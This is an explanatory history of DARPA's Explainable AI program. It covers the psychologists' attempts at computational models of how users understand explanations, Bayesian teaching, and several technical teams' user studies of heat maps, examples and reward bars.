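A prototype may be obsolete before a large experiment on it ends, and small experiments miss rare failures. A computer model that could predict how users would respond to an explanation would spare developers much of this work, and DARPA asked its psychologists to write one. DARPA expected developers to check their explanations with automated techniques as often as they liked, with online crowd workers perhaps monthly, and with more intensive human studies once a year. A working model could have supplied the automated checks, although DARPA did not say that it should.

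Bidders had to decide for themselves what the inputs and outputs of such a program would be. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a user of the invented bird classifier would learn more from a heat map over the tail or from the sentence "it has a wedge-shaped tail". The program would need both explanations in a common form, along with information about what the user already believes and which pictures she will work on. Its output would have to be something an experimenter could check, such as the percentage of the classifier's answers that she predicts correctly. If the program predicted her satisfaction instead, it might favor the other explanation.

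The technical teams' work varied so much that a common form was hard to find. According to Gunning and Aha, Charles River Analytics composed stories from causal models, the University of Texas at Dallas team displayed decision diagrams, Texas A&M used heat maps and topic clusters, and Rutgers selected examples from a system's training data. The psychologists' model had to predict how well all of these would perform.

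### Mueller's two levels of learning

Shane Mueller took on the modeling. Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) gives his grant as $808,450 over four years, partly for "a computational cognitive model of explanatory reasoning". That is about $200,000 a year. Gunning expected a single technical team to cost four to ten times as much, but the grant was only Mueller's share of the psychology team's money.

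Mueller (2020) presented the model to mathematical psychologists that November in *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, eighteen months after DARPA had wanted it. Like Tim Miller, he complained that designers were guessing at what helps users. His model describes two levels on which a user learns to understand a complex system. On the intuitive level, feedback gradually tunes the user's mental model. On the deliberate level, the user builds a mental model, reorganizes it and tests hypotheses about it.

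For the intuitive level, Mueller drew on research into how people learn categories from feedback, such as a 1988 model by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower. Their volunteers diagnosed invented diseases from lists of symptoms and learned the right answer after each guess. In the model, every symptom has a weight, and the weights of the symptoms present add up to a prediction. After the answer, each of those weights changes by the same rule:

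change in weight = learning rate × (outcome − prediction)

The invented image-labeling system is right on 90 percent of daytime pictures and 60 percent of night ones. A user who has seen only daytime pictures expects it to be right 90 percent of the time at night too. If it gets her first night picture wrong and her learning rate is 0.1, then under the rule her expectation for night pictures drops from 0.90 to 0.81. If it gets the next one right, her expectation rises to about 0.83. Her expectation would average about 0.70 after ten night pictures and 0.64 after twenty.

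When several cues are present, people learn about all of them from the same prediction error, so they learn little about one cue if the others already predict the outcome. For example, a user who has blamed every failure on darkness will be slow to notice that a camera used only at night is faulty.

For the deliberate level, Mueller used the theory of knowledge spaces, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985. They represented a person's knowledge as the set of problems the person can solve, then worked out which sets can occur. A user of the image-labeling system might know that it makes mistakes, that it makes more of them at night, and that it does better under street lamps. Three pieces of knowledge can form eight sets. But if each piece depends on the one before it, only four can occur, because nobody knows that street lamps help without knowing that the system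 does worse at night. Someone who knows only that the system makes mistakes is ready to hear that it makes more at night, but not yet that street lamps help.

It makes sense to combine the two levels, because an explanation can change a user's expectations faster than experience can. The user in the example needs about twenty night pictures to approach the right expectation, but the sentence "it is weak at night" could give her that expectation at once. A model with only the feedback rule can't represent the sentence's effect. Mueller's abstract names the two theories he joined but gives no equation for how the levels affect each other, and it reports no results.

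### No record of a test

No public record shows that anyone tested the model against the technical teams' results. Mueller's abstract gives the goal as a better understanding of the explanations that various AI systems need, which is less specific than predicting scores. None of the publications Clancey lists from the program is about a computational model. The team may have sent DARPA an unpublished report.

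Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, who managed the program, wrote in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021) that developing computational models "proved to be a bridge too far". They credit the team with descriptive models instead, such as its diagram of the explanation process. This verdict is compatible with Mueller's talk, because his mathematical model of how users learn does not by itself predict how well a particular explanation will work.

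The difficulty may lie in translating an explanation into a theory's terms. To predict the effect of a heat map, a modeler has to decide which weights it changes or which piece of knowledge it teaches, and neither Gluck and Bower's theory nor Doignon and Falmagne's helps with that. If the modeler decides after watching people use the heat map, the model isn't predicting its effect. DARPA also dropped its plan to have the technical teams compete on common problems, so any results for the model to predict would have come from different tasks, with different users and measures.

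### A teacher who picks examples

The technical team at Rutgers University brought its own mathematical theory. Patrick Shafto, who led the team, had developed it with Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths in a 2014 article on how people teach and learn from examples. The theory, now known as Bayesian teaching, starts from the observation that teachers do not choose examples at random and learners can take this into account.

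In the equations, h is a hypothesis and d is an example. T(d | h) is the probability that someone teaching h picks d. L(h | d) is the probability the learner assigns to h after seeing d, and P(h) is the probability the learner assigned to h before seeing d.

Teacher: T(d | h) = L(h | d) / [L(h | d₁) + L(h | d₂) + …]

Learner: L(h | d) = T(d | h) P(h) / [T(d | h₁) P(h₁) + T(d | h₂) P(h₂) + …]

In the teacher's equation, the more strongly an example would lead the learner to the right hypothesis, the more likely the teacher is to choose it. The learner's equation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The evidence here includes the fact that a teacher chose the example. Each equation depends on the other, so the calculation needs a starting point, usually a learner who ignores how the examples were chosen.

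Suppose someone is teaching a beginner when the bird classifier answers "raven". Under hypothesis 1, it gives that answer for any large black bird. Under hypothesis 2, it does so only if the bird also has a wedge-shaped tail. The beginner thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely. Example a is a large, fan-tailed black bird that the classifier called a raven, which could happen only under hypothesis 1. Example b is a large, wedge-tailed black bird that it called a raven, which could happen under either hypothesis.

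The teacher shows b. Both hypotheses allow b, so a beginner who ignores how the teacher chose it still gives hypothesis 2 a probability of 1/2. But someone teaching hypothesis 1 could have shown either bird. Example a would have raised the beginner's belief in hypothesis 1 to 1, and b would have left it at 1/2, so this teacher would pick a two times in three and b one time in three. Someone teaching hypothesis 2 could only pick b. A beginner who knows this treats the teacher's not showing a as evidence for hypothesis 2, and gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), which is 3/4.

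The teacher can also foresee that the beginner will reason this way. Example b then looks even worse for teaching hypothesis 1, and a second round of the same calculation gives hypothesis 2 a probability of 5/6. A third gives 7/8, and further rounds bring it arbitrarily close to 1. How much a person learns from one example therefore depends on how many rounds of this reasoning the person goes through.

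### Guessing the robot's answer

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues used a program as the teacher to explain ResNet-50, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each photograph, the program compared up to a million sets of four examples, two from each of two categories, and rated each set by how likely it was to lead a simulated learner to the network's answer. The simulated learner calculated how well the photograph fitted each category's pair of examples, then divided one fit by the sum of both. It did not account for how the teacher had chosen the examples, so these experiments used only the part of the theory that describes the teacher.

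The researchers made heat maps from the same idea by treating pixels as examples. They covered each photograph with 1,000 random masks, recorded the probability the network still gave its label each time, and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the probability high. Their formula is the same as that of RISE, an existing engineering method, so the theory supplied a psychological reason for using it. But the learner in this formula is ResNet-50, so the map marks the pixels that support the network's label. Concluding that these pixels would also inform a person requires a further assumption.

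The main experiment had 631 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Yang and colleagues told them that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. For each of 150 photographs, the participants guessed, without feedback, which of two labels the robot had given it. The robot was wrong on 100 of the photographs, a much higher error rate than most users would see. The participants saw different combinations of labels, examples and heat maps, and the table compares those who saw no explanation with those who saw helpful examples and heat maps.

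| Robot's answers that participants predicted correctly | No explanation (76 people) | Examples and heat maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| When the robot was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the robot was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

People without explanations mostly assumed that the robot would label images as they did. When the robot had called a barn a flagpole, for example, they tended to predict "barn". Yang and colleagues call this belief projection. Someone who always did this and always knew the right label would have predicted all of the robot's correct answers and none of its mistakes, or 33 percent of its answers overall. The more familiar the categories were, the worse participants did at spotting the robot's errors.

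Explanations made people more willing to expect a mistake, which helped them predict the robot's answers in an experiment where it was usually mistaken. With a more accurate robot, explanations could have made their predictions worse. If participants had behaved the same way with a robot that was wrong 10 percent of the time, they would have predicted about 80 percent of its answers correctly without explanations and 75 percent with them. Under the same assumption, explanations improve predictions only when the robot is wrong in more than about 36 percent of cases. An intelligence analyst might accept less accurate predictions anyway, since missing an error can do more harm than doubting a correct answer.

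Heat maps improved people's predictions when the robot was wrong and worsened them when it was right. Examples in general made no significant difference. Compared with randomly selected examples, those the program had rated helpful improved predictions when the robot was right but had no clear effect when it was wrong (p = .08).

The simulated learner also scored each set of examples before any participant had seen it, so its scores were a kind of forecast. Higher scores went with better predictions by participants on photographs that the robot labeled correctly (p < .0001), but the scores had no significant relationship to participants' predictions on photographs it labeled wrongly (p = .89). Yang and colleagues conclude that their program can identify which explanations will improve predictions and which are problematic. Their data support this only for the robot's correct answers, and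 DARPA's analyst most needs help with the wrong ones.

One likely reason is that the simulated learner shared its parameters with the network it was learning about, a choice justified on the grounds that such networks match human labels well. But people and the network disagree about the photographs the network gets wrong. After a few photographs of flagpoles, the simulated learner may label a picture of a barn as a flagpole, while a person can see that it is a barn.

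Gunning and Aha reported in 2019 that, in earlier Rutgers experiments with familiar categories, explanations let users accurately calibrate their trust in a model's predictions. The figures from 2021 support a weaker claim, because participants with both kinds of explanation still missed 56 percent of the robot's errors. In a second study, 74 people saw a photograph and chose which of two pairs of examples they thought had influenced the AI more. They picked the program's helpful pair over a random one 53 percent of the time, barely above chance, and over a deliberately unhelpful one 64 percent of the time, so the same equation can also select examples that confuse people.

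### Reading a heat map

In a follow-up, *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) acknowledged that the simulated learner's predictions had correlated only weakly with what people did. They replaced the simulated learner with a theory of how people read heat maps. A user starts by assuming that the AI will give the label she would give. She then compares the heat map with the one she would draw to justify each possible label, and shifts her belief toward the label whose map it resembles most.

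Their model has the same form as the learner's equation, with Bayes' rule combining a starting belief with evidence. The evidence term is

P(map | label, picture) = λ exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

where similarity runs from 0, for two maps with no overlap, to 1, for maps with the same pattern. The number λ sets how sharply a mismatch counts against a label, and it is the only number in the model that the researchers had to adjust. The exponential form comes from Roger Shepard's law of generalization, a finding from 1987 that people extend what they have learned about one thing to another less and less, along a roughly exponential curve, as the two become less alike.

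In one of their examples, a photograph makes people expect the answer "toaster", but the AI has answered "quill". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user gives "toaster" a probability of 0.8 and "quill" 0.2. The heat map has a similarity of 0.9 to what people outline for a quill and 0.3 to what they outline for a toaster. If λ is 5, the map is exp(5 × 0.6) ≈ 20 times as probable under "quill" as under "toaster", and the user's probability for "quill" rises from 0.2 to about 0.83.

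Yang and colleagues measured the starting beliefs by asking one group to predict the AI's answers to 89 photographs without heat maps, then averaging the responses. Other participants outlined the regions they thought mattered for each label. A further group predicted the AI's answers with heat maps, and the predictions of the researchers' model for each photograph correlated strongly with that group's responses (.86). The model's predictions got worse when the researchers replaced its similarity measure with a simple pixel-by-pixel difference, or replaced Shepard's curve with one that did not fall steadily.

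This comes closer than Mueller's abstract to what DARPA had asked for, because it takes an explanation and a user's beliefs as input and gives a number that researchers can test in an experiment. But it covers only one kind of explanation and a choice between two labels, and it predicts only a group's average answer. It also needs two experiments with people before it can predict the outcome of a third. Once researchers have collected the starting beliefs and drawings, a developer could score any number of heat-map designs on the same photographs without recruiting more people.

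An easier way to forecast would be to train a second program to imitate users. Yang and colleagues objected that this program would be another black box, because nobody could tell why it made its predictions or whether they would hold for a new kind of picture. They also wrote that there were "no computationally precise theories" of how people interpret explanations from AI. They evidently did not count Mueller's model as one, though he had presented it in the same DARPA program less than two years earlier.

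### When the teacher misjudges the learner

Bayesian teaching assumes that the teacher knows what the learner already believes and how the learner reasons. The raven example shows how much depends on this assumption. The teacher assumes that the learner starts out undecided, and so shows the same wedge-tailed bird in every row of the table.

| Learner | Belief afterward that only wedge-tailed birds count |
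|---|---|
| Undecided, takes the example at face value | 50% |
| Undecided, allows for the teacher's choice | 75% |
| Undecided, takes the reasoning one round further | 83% |
| 90 percent sure that any large black bird counts, allows for the teacher's choice | 25% |
| 90 percent sure that any large black bird counts, takes the example at face value | 10% |

A teacher who expected 75 percent could be wrong by 65 percentage points. The 2022 method addresses the first assumption by measuring starting beliefs, but it measured them in people predicting how an AI would label everyday photographs. An analyst with ten years' experience of an algorithm would start with different beliefs, which might also vary from one analyst to another.

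The strong correlation in 2022 suggests that people on average read heat maps roughly as the model describes, but the experiments with images do not show whether users take into account how a teacher chose the examples. The on-screen instructions described the four examples only as members of the two categories, so participants had little reason to think about a teacher. They also spent only about six seconds on each of the 150 photographs, so they had little time to work out why someone had omitted a picture.

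Users may be better off if they don't assume that a helpful teacher chose the example. If a company puts the wedge-tailed raven in its brochure because it is the prettier picture, and would have done so under either hypothesis, the picture is no evidence about the classifier. A customer should then stay at 50 percent, but one who assumes the picture was chosen to teach would move to 75 percent.

Bayes' rule can also only move belief among hypotheses that the learner is already considering. In the Rutgers experiments, the two labels were on the screen, so the right answer was always one of them. The office worker who thought her manager set the door screen by remote control had no such list. If she had never thought of sensors, Bayes' rule could not have led her to them, whatever sequence of red and green she saw. Mueller's deliberate level, on which users build and reorganize their mental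 models, was meant to describe how a person arrives at a new hypothesis, but neither he nor the Rutgers team published an equation for that part of the problem.

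## How much did the psychology change what the technical teams built?

The Rutgers team used Bayesian teaching, a theory that Shafto and his coauthors had published in 2014, three years before the program began, so the team did not get it from DARPA's psychologists. Its use shows that a technical team drew on psychology, but not that the psychology team influenced anyone. Any other technical team that included psychologists or had studied explanation before could also have drawn on psychology without the psychology team's influence.

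A technical team could show that the psychologists influenced it by citing their work as the reason for a design choice, using their questionnaires, changing a system on their advice, publishing with them, or crediting them afterward. A citation attached to a particular question in an experiment shows what the researchers took from a paper, while one in an introduction may mean only that they knew of it. Dates also matter, since a review published in 2018 could not have been the basis for a study done in 2017.

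Joint publication is the easiest sign of influence to check. Clancey lists ten papers and reports that he co-wrote as a member of the psychology team. None of his coauthors is among the technical team leaders whom Gunning and Aha thank by name, but the list leaves out work the team published without him. Clancey describes the team's task as "formulating and presenting to AI researchers psychological models of explanation", but this description does not show what the AI researchers did with the models.

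### Commentators on video games

Oregon State University's team wanted to explain game-playing programs to people with no background in AI. Before building anything, it studied people who explain games for a living. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) analyzed shoutcasters, who give live commentary on professional matches of StarCraft II, a game in which two players build bases and armies and fight in real time. Shoutcasters cannot see or hear their audience, so they have to guess what viewers want to know.

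The researchers picked one game at random from each of ten tournament matches played in 2016 and 2017. Sixteen shoutcasters, working in pairs, had commented on the games. The researchers discarded jokes and other irrelevant remarks, then sorted the remaining 1,024 explanations by the question or questions each one answered.

| Question the shoutcasters answered | Explanations |
|---|---|
| What is the player doing, or what is the state of the game? | 595 |
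| What could happen, or what could the player have done? | 376 |
| How should someone play? | 233 |
| How good was that action? | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 |

Fewer than 3 percent of the explanations answered "why did" questions. This surprised Dodge and colleagues, because about 19 percent of participants in an earlier study by Brian Lim and Anind Dey had asked for such answers. Dodge's team suggests that knowledgeable viewers may have expected most of the players' moves and not needed reasons, or may have wanted reasons that shoutcasters had no time to give, since explaining a move means connecting it to earlier events during the match. Shoutcasters sometimes stated a general rule instead. One pair said that a player facing enemy units on the far side of the map needs more fighters, which also implied why he was building fewer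 workers.

Dodge and colleagues also tracked what the shoutcasters looked at. The shoutcasters almost always kept on screen a list of what each player was building. They switched to the list of each player's units 51 times, 30 of them because a fight was approaching, and they tended to check the losses after a fight. The researchers concluded that explanation systems should give priority to what a program is doing and what it can see. Many systems at the time mostly displayed how well the program was performing.

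The psychology team had little influence on Dodge and colleagues' study of shoutcasters. The study cites a 2017 essay by Hoffman and Klein on the stages of explaining, but only to illustrate how hard the shoutcasters' job is. It takes its categories of question from Lim and Dey, and analyzes the shoutcasters' search for information with the theory of information foraging, which Pirolli had helped develop. The paper came out in November 2017, three months before the first version of the psychologists' literature review. Margaret Burnett, a co-author, had also co-written the 2012 study of the AuPair music recommender, so Oregon State already had expertise on mental models.

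The technical teams also influenced the psychologists. Mueller and colleagues held up the shoutcaster study as a model of how to study human explaining. Its method suited them because it examined experts doing their real jobs, but its results fit their theories less well. They regard explaining as an interaction that often starts with a surprise, while shoutcasters talk throughout the match and get no response from their listeners. The study also did not measure whether viewers understood the game better afterward. An explanation system that gave answers in the same proportions as the shoutcasters would seldom answer the first question on DARPA's list, "why did you do that?"

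### What 124 students learned about a game-playing agent

The Oregon State team next tested explanations on people. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built a simple game in which an agent had to attack one of four quadrants of a map each turn. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. The agent had learned to play by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to estimate the future reward each will bring.

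Such a program usually has one estimate for each action, which tells a user what it prefers but not why. Anderson and colleagues had theirs learn a separate estimate for each of six kinds of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one. The agent added them up and chose the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here s is the state of the game, a is an action, and each numbered Q is the agent's estimate of its future score from one kind of reward. The researchers displayed the six estimates as bars, so a person could see, for example, that the agent had avoided an attack because it predicted damage to an ally. They also made heat maps showing which properties of objects in the game most affected each estimate. They measured these effects by changing one property at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy.

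The participants were 124 people at Oregon State who were not majoring in computer science and had never taken a course in AI. One group saw reward bars, another saw heat maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation if it had one. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on whether they covered four basic ideas, one of which was that the agent tries to maximize its score.

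People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = .005). Across all groups, people who had reward bars did better than people who didn't (p = .012), while the advantage of heat maps was less certain (p = .086). The two kinds of explanation also drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was maximizing its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen heat maps.

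Reward bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. It often predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side, even when attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit its allies, and it kept predicting such accidents after the random actions stopped. Only eight people pointed this out, all of whom had seen reward bars. DARPA wanted explanations that would let users discover such faults, but about seven in eight of those who saw the bars did not mention this one.

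The prediction results were more mixed. No group got better at predicting over the 14 decisions. At four of them, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. At three others, the group with both kinds of explanation did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people with both tried to consider everything they had seen, while a person with no explanation could succeed by guessing that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. The group with both also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand.

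The p-values probably overstate how certain the results are. The researchers randomly assigned whole lab sessions, rather than individual people, to a kind of explanation. People in the same session may have resembled one another for other reasons, such as being free at the same hour, but the analysis treats all 124 people as independent.

Of the studies described here, this one shows the clearest influence from the psychology team, though the psychologists affected how Oregon State tested its explanations more than what it built. Anderson and colleagues cite the team's 2018 paper on metrics as a source for two of their methods, asking a written question at the end and collecting predictions during the task. They also cite older research on how people understand diabetes care or search engines for both methods. The reward bars in the explanations came from earlier work by members of the Oregon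 State team, and the heat maps came from a method in computer vision. The design principles, such as not overwhelming the user, came from a 2015 paper that Burnett had co-written.

### An agent that had nothing to explain

Charles River Analytics wanted to give users causal explanations, which describe what would have made a program act differently. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent the team trained to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent regularly completed most or all of the first level and sometimes turned onto a side path just before an enemy reached it.

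The team expected to say that the agent had gone west to avoid an enemy and would have gone straight if the enemy had not been there. But when the researchers removed the enemy or changed something else, the agent's reactions made no sense. After much debugging, they tested the agent itself. They gave it fewer enemies, marked parts of the board as already covered, or moved the player somewhere else, and its score fell sharply each time. The agent had memorized good moves for situations it had met in training and had no general rule for others. The researchers compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because it is in the script.

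Psychological theory could not have solved this problem, because no contrastive explanation fits an agent that responds inconsistently when its situation changes. But asking "why this rather than that?" led the team to discover that a seemingly skilled player was unreliable, whereas a heat map might have made the same player look sensible.

Charles River also ran into a problem that psychologists had described but not solved. The team built a separate causal model of how conditions in a game affect an agent's choices. Many changes could reverse a single choice, so the team had to decide which ones to mention. Druce and colleagues illustrate the problem with a well-known puzzle in which flowers die because nobody watered them, and people blame the gardener even though the Queen of England could also have saved them. The team describes automating this judgment as "a research frontier". The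 research that Miller and the psychology team reviewed can explain why people name the gardener, but an engineer needs a procedure that works for any game.

For its final study, Charles River recruited people who had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. They defended a base with two groups of five soldiers and could hand control of one group to an AI. The AI helped in some situations and hurt in others, so players had a reason to learn its strengths and weaknesses. They played without the AI, then with it, and then with it again after seeing explanations. Druce and colleagues report that explanations improved the players' mental models and their performance with the AI. They found no significant improvement without explanations. Because the games with explanations came last, practice may also have contributed to the gains.

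These players had arrived with what Druce and colleagues call "impressively wrong mental models", partly because of their experience with the AI in commercial games. Such beliefs were hard to change, as Feltovich's research on medical students would suggest. The team need not have learned this from DARPA's psychologists, since the researchers could have noticed it in their own data. Gunning and Aha trace the design of Charles River's interface to cognitive systems engineering, which studies how people and machines share mental work. That field overlaps with the psychologists' field, but they did not create it.

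### Ideas the teams brought with them

Several other technical teams used psychological ideas that probably came from outside the program's psychology team. Gunning and Aha, who described each team's approach in 2019, do not credit any design to the psychology team. The table gives the main examples.

| Team | Psychological idea in the design | How the team used it |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA | Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe | The system keeps a model of the user's beliefs and tries to infer what the user wants to know |
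| PARC | Common ground and a computer model of human thinking | User and system agree on the meaning of terms, and the model links these terms to patterns that a neural network has learned |
| Berkeley | Models of the user's beliefs | The system uses them to choose among possible explanations |
| Raytheon BBN | Theories of argument and teaching | The system offers statements, pictures, similar cases and reasons for rejecting other answers |
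| SRI | Attention in human vision | The network picks out the parts of a picture that support its answer |
| Rutgers | Bayesian teaching | The system selects examples that would lead a learner to its conclusion |

UCLA's design comes closest to what the psychologists recommended. One part of the system carries out a task and represents what it perceives as a graph that breaks a scene into objects, actions and causes. Another part talks with the user, works out what they are asking, and selects the relevant piece of the graph. This fits the psychologists' view that an explanation depends on what the listener already knows, and it goes beyond DARPA's requirements. However, the design may have had other sources, since tutoring systems had modeled their learners for decades and UCLA's team had its own specialists in human-robot dialogue.

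PARC used ACT-R, a theory of human memory and reasoning that researchers can run as a computer program. The team put an ACT-R model between a neural network that controlled a simulated drone and the person trying to understand it. Pirolli, whose account of intelligence analysts appears in the psychologists' review, helped write PARC's 2021 paper on the project. So the program's working computational models of human thinking came mainly from technical teams, even though DARPA had asked the psychologists to write one.

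The teams that explained image classifiers used psychology in different ways. At SRI, ideas about attention shaped the network itself, as researchers modeled its attention mechanisms on the brain's visual system. Such a mechanism can produce an appealing heat map without any theory of what the viewer will learn from it. Berkeley distinguished "reflexive" explanations, which ignore the user, from "rational" ones, which depend on a model of the user's beliefs. Raytheon BBN's arguments against alternative answers may not have come from the psychologists, since DARPA had already listed "why not something else?" among the user's questions.

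Gunning and Aha describe the algorithms and displays of the teams at Texas A&M, the University of Texas at Dallas and Carnegie Mellon without naming a psychological theory. These teams may still have listened to the psychologists, since a summary of a few paragraphs can leave out advice that changed the wording of a screen.

### How the psychologists shaped the tests

The psychology team had its clearest effect on how the program evaluated explanations. Gunning and Aha report that the Naval Research Laboratory prepared a framework for the first evaluations with the psychologists' help, and that the technical teams used it as a template. They also say the psychologists advised those teams "on methods for evaluating the effectiveness" of their explanations. DARPA had originally also asked for advice on what an effective explanation requires.

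The psychologists did not start from nothing. DARPA had listed possible measures in 2016, before it chose them.

| What to assess | DARPA's list, 2016 | Framework for the first evaluations, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| User's satisfaction | Yes | Yes |
| User's mental model | Yes | Yes |
| Performance on the task | Yes | Yes |
| Appropriate trust | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of the explanation, judged against set criteria | No | Yes |
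| User's ability to correct errors | Yes, for extra credit | No |

The main new category, the goodness of an explanation, came from the psychologists' review. The framework's list of measures left out error correction, though having users correct a system is a direct test of whether they understand it.

The template called for four conditions. People would use a system without its explanations, with all of them, or with only some of them, and in the control condition they would use a comparable system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the first two would show whether the explanations helped, and the third could show which parts mattered. The fourth would show whether a team had made its system less capable in order to make it explainable.

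Oregon State's experiment fits much of this template: its groups saw both explanations, one of them, or neither. But engineers routinely remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, and psychologists have long used control groups, so the team might have designed the same experiment without the framework.

The technical teams followed the psychologists' advice on which outcomes to measure. The main results from Oregon State, Charles River and the Rutgers experiment with heat maps and examples are about mental models, predictions or performance, and none of the three relies mainly on satisfaction ratings. DARPA had also asked for the kinds of measures they used, so the psychologists were not solely responsible for the choice.

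### Why the common tests disappeared

DARPA dropped its plan for a competition on common problems. Gunning and colleagues write in their 2021 retrospective that it "quickly became clear" that exploring many approaches to many kinds of problem would be more valuable. DARPA had already relaxed the plan by 2019, when Gunning and Aha expected the developers and the evaluator to choose the problems together.

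Charles River's experience supports this decision. The team's first StarCraft II scenario failed because it required an AI whose behavior was too sophisticated to explain to a non-expert in the hour or so available. The researchers had to simplify the game, the agent and the explanations together, and they concluded that designers must tailor explanations closely to the situation. A single problem set by the government might have suited one team's system but made another's impossible to explain in the time allowed.

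The change made the teams' results hard to compare. Oregon State measured how well students described a game-playing agent, while Rutgers measured how often online workers guessed an image classifier's answers. Nobody can tell from these results which team's explanations were better, or whether teams that used more psychology did better. If several teams had explained the same classifier to the same kind of user, DARPA could at least have begun to answer that question.

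The Naval Research Laboratory's group, led by Eric Vorm, developed a system for scoring the design of each team's user studies. It covered the task, the explanations, the choice of users, the hypothesis, and how the researchers collected and analyzed data. This encouraged better experiments, but a careful study could score well even if it showed that an explanation was useless.

The program ran one major evaluation in its first phase and two in its second. Gunning and colleagues estimate that about 12,700 people took part in its user studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 did the experiments on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Large samples help to detect small effects, but DARPA designed the program for intelligence analysts and military operators, and online workers guessing a robot's answers don't have their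 experience or responsibility.

### The managers' two accounts

In 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote that DARPA chose the name "explainable AI" over names such as "interpretable AI" partly because it reflected an "interest in the human psychology of explanation". They described the work as still in progress, with the psychologists collecting cases and advising on evaluation.

The 2021 retrospective is more definite about what the psychologists achieved. Gunning and colleagues call the team's descriptive models "critical to supporting the effective evaluation approaches", again crediting the psychologists' contribution to testing. They do not say that a technical team redesigned an explanation because of the psychologists' theories.

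Gunning and colleagues also observe that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with specialists in experimental psychology or in how people use computers. This suggests that psychologists inside a technical team were more useful than a separate team that all eleven technical teams could consult. But the comparison is informal, and stronger universities may have found it easier to recruit such specialists and build good systems. Gunning and colleagues add that researchers still need to draw more on psychology and human factors to measure explanations, even though the program had funded a team of psychologists for four years.

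The managers moved toward the psychologists' position on differences between users, which DARPA had not considered critical in 2016. By 2021, Gunning and colleagues had concluded that "different user types require different types of explanations". Their example is a doctor who has to explain a diagnosis to a colleague, a patient or a review board. They think a system that adapts its explanations to each user is still far off. The managers may have drawn their conclusion about user types from the psychologists' review or from watching the technical teams work with different groups.

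DARPA had expected explainability to reduce accuracy, but the managers also found evidence that training a system to explain itself could improve its performance, perhaps because the explanations give it more to learn from. This finding is about how machines learn, which the psychologists' theories don't address. All four people who wrote the retrospective had helped to run, evaluate or support the program, so their account is informed but not independent.

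### The psychologists' own verdict

The psychologists were more critical of the program's assumptions. In 2022, Hoffman, Miller and Clancey objected to treating users as passive recipients of explanations. The psychologists and Miller developed this objection in a 2023 paper on the value of explainable AI to users, which Clancey lists among his work on the program.

The psychologists later criticized a diagram of the explanation process that had guided early research, including DARPA's program. In the diagram, the system delivers an explanation and researchers then measure its effects on the user. They called this a programmer's view that left out self-explanation. Gunning and Aha had already published a diagram with the same steps and measures in 2019 and described it as the psychology team's own model. The psychologists thus seem to have been criticizing, at least in part, the framework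 they had given the program.

The psychologists also questioned permanent displays of reasons, because people mostly want explanations after a surprise and the displays may take up screen space that users need for something else. But the evaluation template had called for explanations of every recommendation, decision and action. Oregon State's results support the psychologists' later view, because explanations added little at some decisions and seemed to get in the way at others. An experiment that follows the template can show whether constant explanations help, but not whether explanations given only after a surprise would work better.

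They also warned against developing explanations on convenient substitute tasks, such as classifying birds, and wanted researchers to test systems on representative users and experts. Most of the program's participants were neither analysts nor operators. Game players were at least close to the intended users of a game-playing system. Oregon State's game also let researchers give every participant the same decisions, which would have been much harder in a realistic task with a few busy experts.

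The psychologists did see progress. They wrote that researchers were "escaping these assumptions" and cited some of the technical teams' work as good practice. Oregon State had interviewed people about why they thought an agent had acted as it did, and the psychologists recommended this as a way to learn how users reason. They also cited Charles River's work on contrasts and UCLA's on counterfactual explanations. Some of the principles in the 2023 paper therefore came from the technical teams' experiments, just as the shoutcaster study had contributed to the earlier review.

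Some of the psychologists' advice also came late. In 2021, the year the program ended, they published a technical report with recommendations for testing people and AI together. Their paper on how much rigor such tests need followed in 2023. The technical teams had been running formal evaluations since fall 2018.

### Advice that left no record

DARPA also paid the psychologists to talk to the technical teams, but published papers are a poor guide to what those conversations achieved. For example, a psychologist might have persuaded an engineer to drop a confusing heat map, and neither would have had much reason to write about it. The psychologists' scorecard, which came out of such discussions, could have provided some evidence. Scoring all eleven teams' systems again at the end of the program would have shown how many had moved beyond surface features, though not whether the psychologists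 were the cause.

The technical teams also reported to DARPA at the end of the program, and the psychologists cite Charles River's final evaluation report in their 2023 paper. Reports like this could show which measures each team used and whether anyone changed a design because of advice. A researcher could also compare early versions of the teams' interfaces with later ones and ask the designers about each change.

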